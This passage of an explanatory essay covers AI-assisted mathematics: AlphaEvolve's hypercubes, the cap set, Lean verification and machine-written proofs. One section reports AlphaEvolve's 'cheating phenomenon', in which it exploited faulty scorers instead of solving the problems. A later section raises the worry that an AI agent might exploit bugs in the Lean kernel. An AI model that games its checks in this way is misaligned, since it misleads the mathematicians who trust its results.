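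This partly answers Davis's doubt in 2024 that a readable program would again lead to new mathematics. But it took almost two years, and Williamson told his audience it was the only case he knew of where AlphaEvolve had given a solution for general n. The joint paper uses a looser standard and cites earlier examples that extended to infinite families.

### Later proofs

Other mathematicians have since built on the theorem. Every Bruhat interval has a geometric counterpart, a Richardson variety, with an open part and a boundary. For the new hypercubes, the open part has a large family of symmetries, and Ellenberg and colleagues asked whether these extend to the boundary. In *Unexpected toric Richardson varieties* (March 2026), Gorsky, Kim and Sherman-Bennett proved that they do. Their theorem covers every case in which the open part is a product of copies of the nonzero complex numbers, and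 they use the hypercubes as an infinite family of examples.

In October, Elek's *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) gave a second proof that the intervals are hypercubes. Elek writes the top permutation as a shortest possible sequence of swaps between neighbours. The sequence is "magic" if exactly one way of deleting swaps from it leaves the bottom permutation. The deleted swaps then act as the switches, because restoring each selection of them gives a different permutation in the interval. For n = 4, the sequence has five swaps and the bottom permutation uses one, so the dimension is 4. For n = 8, the sequence has twenty swaps and the bottom permutation uses eight, so the dimension is 12.

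Elek builds the magic sequence for each power of 2 from two copies of the previous one. He conjectures that every hypercube in Bruhat order has such a sequence, and he has checked this for permutations of up to six items. Neither follow-up depends on the evolved program, because the bit-reversal rule the team extracted and the theorem it proved were enough to work from.

### The 512-string cap set again

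Ellenberg and colleagues think it is probably no coincidence that the hypercube project produced a large improvement, a readable program and a proof for every n. All three were likely possible because there was a simple pattern to find. The problem also had only a small literature, which fits the preference Ellenberg stated in his 2024 slides: "DeepMind wants to work on hard problems; I want to work on easy problems". He and his colleagues write that on heavily studied problems, AlphaEvolve and similar systems have typically made small improvements that are hard to interpret.

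Their example is FunSearch's own cap set of 512 strings. Two years after the *Nature* paper, they had the program and an explicit description of the set but no "satisfying story" of why it is so large, and they add that there may be none. Readable code had led them to an explanation for the hypercubes.

In November 2026 Holden supplied part of such a story, starting from the classical 112-string cap set for n = 6, which the *Nature* team had already noticed was similar to FunSearch's set. Swapping 1 and 2 in the last two digits of every string leaves the 112-string set unchanged, and 16 of its strings end in 00. Holden proved that any cap set with this symmetry yields another whose strings are two digits longer. If the original has s strings, c of them ending in 00, the new one has 4(s + c). For the 112-string set, that gives 4 × (112 + 16) = 512, and an invertible linear change of coordinates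 turns the result into FunSearch's set. This derives the number 512 from the older set but doesn't explain why nobody has found anything larger.

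## 2025 to 2026: trust and checking when machines also write the proofs

Anyone with a computer could confirm the record 512-string cap set on the day *Nature* published it, almost three years before Holden's derivation. Ellenberg saw no hallucination problem in FunSearch because ordinary code assessed the results. This kind of checking works for finite objects with an exact test. By late 2026, machines were also proving general theorems, and in at least one famous case no person had read the whole proof.

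### What running code can settle

Checking the 130,816 pairs of strings requires only a simple rule for finding the third string that would complete a forbidden triple. Where the two strings have the same digit, the third has it too, and where they differ, the third has the remaining digit. For example, the third string for 01120212 and 01201210 is 01012211. A student could write the whole checker in about ten lines, without trusting DeepMind's evaluator.

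The check settles a claim about one set at one length. The bit-reversal theorem that came out of the AlphaEvolve run covers every power of 2, and no computer can check them all. Even a single case soon becomes too big to list. At n = 1,024, the interval contains $2^{5120}$ permutations. The theorem therefore needed a proof, and the team had learned what to prove from the readable part of the program.

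Besides hallucination, a search like this can go wrong because its evaluator rewards the wrong thing, even if the evaluator uses no language model.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The team included Terence Tao and Adam Wagner, who later ran the hypercube search for Ellenberg. According to Quanta Magazine, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

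The researchers also ran into what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited faults in the set-up instead of solving the problem. One fault was a scorer that tested a condition at finitely many points when it had to hold at infinitely many. If a function has to be positive everywhere and the scorer checks only points on a grid, a function that dips below zero between them still gets full marks. Another was unreliable answers from cheap language models used in some set-ups. FunSearch had avoided relying on such answers. The cap set evaluator has neither weakness, since its condition is exact and it tests every case.

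For most of these problems the researchers gave up on readable programs. They used what they call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a good object within a time limit, say 100 seconds. Each program gets the score of the best object it finds. Georgiev and colleagues concede that such programs are hard to interpret. People can study the object instead, the "mere list of numbers" that Ellenberg ranked lower in 2023. An expert can still learn from such an object. Those found for one problem, the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, inspired a paper by Tao.

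In a second mode, the generalizer, AlphaEvolve searches for one program that works for every n, and the program is scored over a range of sizes. This mode did better when the researchers showed it good solutions only for small n. In their introduction and conclusions, the researchers write that in "many cases" people, other AI tools or AlphaEvolve itself could interpret and generalize a construction, but that a complete path from discovery to a machine-checked proof was possible only "in rare cases". They give no figures there for how often results generalized.

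One of those rare cases concerns Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The aim is to make them as small as possible, here in a space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve found several new constructions. One of them, for primes that leave remainder 1 on division by 4, shows that

$$\tfrac14 p^3+\tfrac78 p^2-\tfrac18$$

points are enough. For p = 5 that is 53 points out of 125. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived formulas for the sizes of such sets and proved them, and the researchers compared the formulas with sets that the programs had actually built. In one instance a third system, AlphaProof, then turned the proof into Lean, the language in which a computer can check every step.

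This did not work in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and gave only an approximate size, so there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sets. The proof was also too difficult for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues had to check it by hand.

Readability helped in a different way on a related problem about Nikodym sets. For every point of the space, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. AlphaEvolve's first program in three dimensions built complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse with Deep Think. The researchers used simpler surfaces and some probabilistic ideas instead, and got a better construction than both the program's and the previous best. They call the program's version "a great jumping-off point for human intuition", which is close to what Ellenberg had said about FunSearch.

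### What Lean guarantees

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does the checking. Proofs can use Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that more than 700 people have built.

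Writing formal proofs used to be very slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can fill space, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its system had generated in 11 days.

If the kernel works properly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. That still leaves a good deal to check, particularly when an AI wrote the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, sets four tests:

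1. The formal statement says what the mathematicians meant.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a different one.
4. The proof is valid.

Software can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a person who knows both Lean and the subject. The post illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when n is at least 3. The version looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. Nobody could prove it, so this slip would be noticed. But if a slip made the statement too easy to prove, the proof could be valid and the slip could go unnoticed.

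Sometimes even reading a theorem's statement takes serious work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. The author considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Using a proof to check its own statement is odd, but it makes some sense here because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false.

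The kernel can also contain bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a short spike of discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, much as AlphaEvolve had exploited faulty scorers. Breitner calls this concern theoretical and had not seen an agent try it without being asked.

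One defence is to run several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. The other is to use a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Breitner had just built such a checker, con-leche, when it was needed for a new proof.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that they cover 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that the model had tried. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, the type most like a cap set, because examining one object may be enough to check them. Most of the others settle a general statement by proof.

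About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers over a sign error, and none of the three included Lean code. Leech and colleagues add that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

The episode makes a fair case for formal proof, but according to the Xena blog, the Lean code for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with any does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had published what code it had and never claimed that it covered every main theorem. As of mid-November, nobody had run the four tests systematically on the collection, though the blog's author saw no reason to expect failures.

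### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis passed all four tests in about a day. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which controls how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on AI and mathematics, reported that Alpöge's expertise had guided repeated attempts until, by his own account, he could no longer keep up with Claude. His efforts to get a readable text from Claude produced more than 250,000 pages, which he did not share. He published only the Lean library, which is 17 million lines long.

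People had to read only a tiny part. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted. It says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. This makes the Riemann hypothesis a much easier case than the classification of finite simple groups, even though the proof of the hypothesis is longer than anyone could read.

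*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) logged the checks as they finished. All 175,187 files compiled. The main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the library had not added an extra assumption. An independent checker called nanoda accepted the full proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model was involved in both the proof and its verification. The verdicts came from the checkers, and anyone with the hardware could run them again, so Claude's involvement in both matters less than it may seem.

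On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same raw proof file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem it proves exactly matches Mathlib's statement. The final checks ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the library could not have interfered with them.

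As in FunSearch, where Ellenberg had praised this division of labour, a language model makes proposals and ordinary code checks them. In 2023 this gave certainty about one set of 512 strings, and it now does so for infinitely many numbers. The full check needs roughly 100 gigabytes of memory, according to Sutherland's instructions, while any laptop can test the 130,816 pairs of strings in the 2023 set.

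Machine-written proofs also remove one reason for wanting readable output. In the hypercube work, people read a program because they needed an idea for a proof. When a machine supplies the proof too, the remaining reason is the one Ellenberg gave in 2023, that he learns something from reading the program.

### Whether a checked proof is enough

On the day of the release, Quanta Magazine expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone fully understood it, once Lean experts had confirmed it. Some mathematicians think understanding is the main thing, and that such a proof leaves it out. "Ultimately, the goal of mathematics is to understand mathematical phenomena," Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University says in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). He does not want an AI that only reports that a theorem is true.

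He was Lean's first user and does not oppose formal proof. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but they fear that a rushed one will do lasting damage.

Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians risk losing the direct experience of understanding. He also said that any piece of mathematics has infinitely many formulations, and that human values govern the choice among them. A proof checker can't help with that choice because it treats clumsy and illuminating formulations alike.

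Hales instead cares most about the reliability of mathematics in support of science and civilization. By that standard, the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear success, and its length is hardly a drawback.

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants mathematicians to preserve the human ability to understand and explore the subject, but not to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He argues that the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He admits that he fears for his own job, and thinks many recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research. Juhász and Avigad are closer than the division into two camps implies, since both count understanding among the aims. Juhász disagrees with the view that understanding has to be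 personal and come through slow, contemplative work.

If a result may come first and its explanation later, it matters a good deal whether the explanation arrives. Alpöge expects others to simplify his argument massively, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that explains its new ideas. The team behind the hypercubes understood them within days, but even a partial explanation of the 512-string cap set took almost three years. Both began with a program that fits on a page or two, so neither is much of a guide to explaining 17 million lines.

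People can learn from machine-written proofs that are readable. Ravi Vakil of Stanford University and two colleagues were studying how spheres sit inside certain geometric spaces, and they asked a Google system to prove a simple case. They could follow its proof line by line. "The clarity of the argument gave us a new idea," Vakil told Quanta Magazine. They sketched a proof of the general case, and the system filled in the details. This extends Ellenberg's claim about programs to proofs. As with the programs, people read the machine's solution to a special case and saw how to extend it.

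Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, doubts that any technical fact can settle the dispute. A hard proof used to be significant more or less automatically, but that changed when proofs became easy to produce. He argues that mathematicians now have to decide what they value, and that they can honestly change their answer, just as appraisers could lower the value of gold if someone invented alchemy.

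Ellenberg seems to have said nothing in the press about the AI-written proofs of autumn 2026. His published comments from that year are about the hypercubes. "We didn't ask AlphaEvolve to find big hypercubes," he told Quanta Magazine. The team could not have discovered the hypercubes using Lean, because nobody had yet written a statement about them for it to check.
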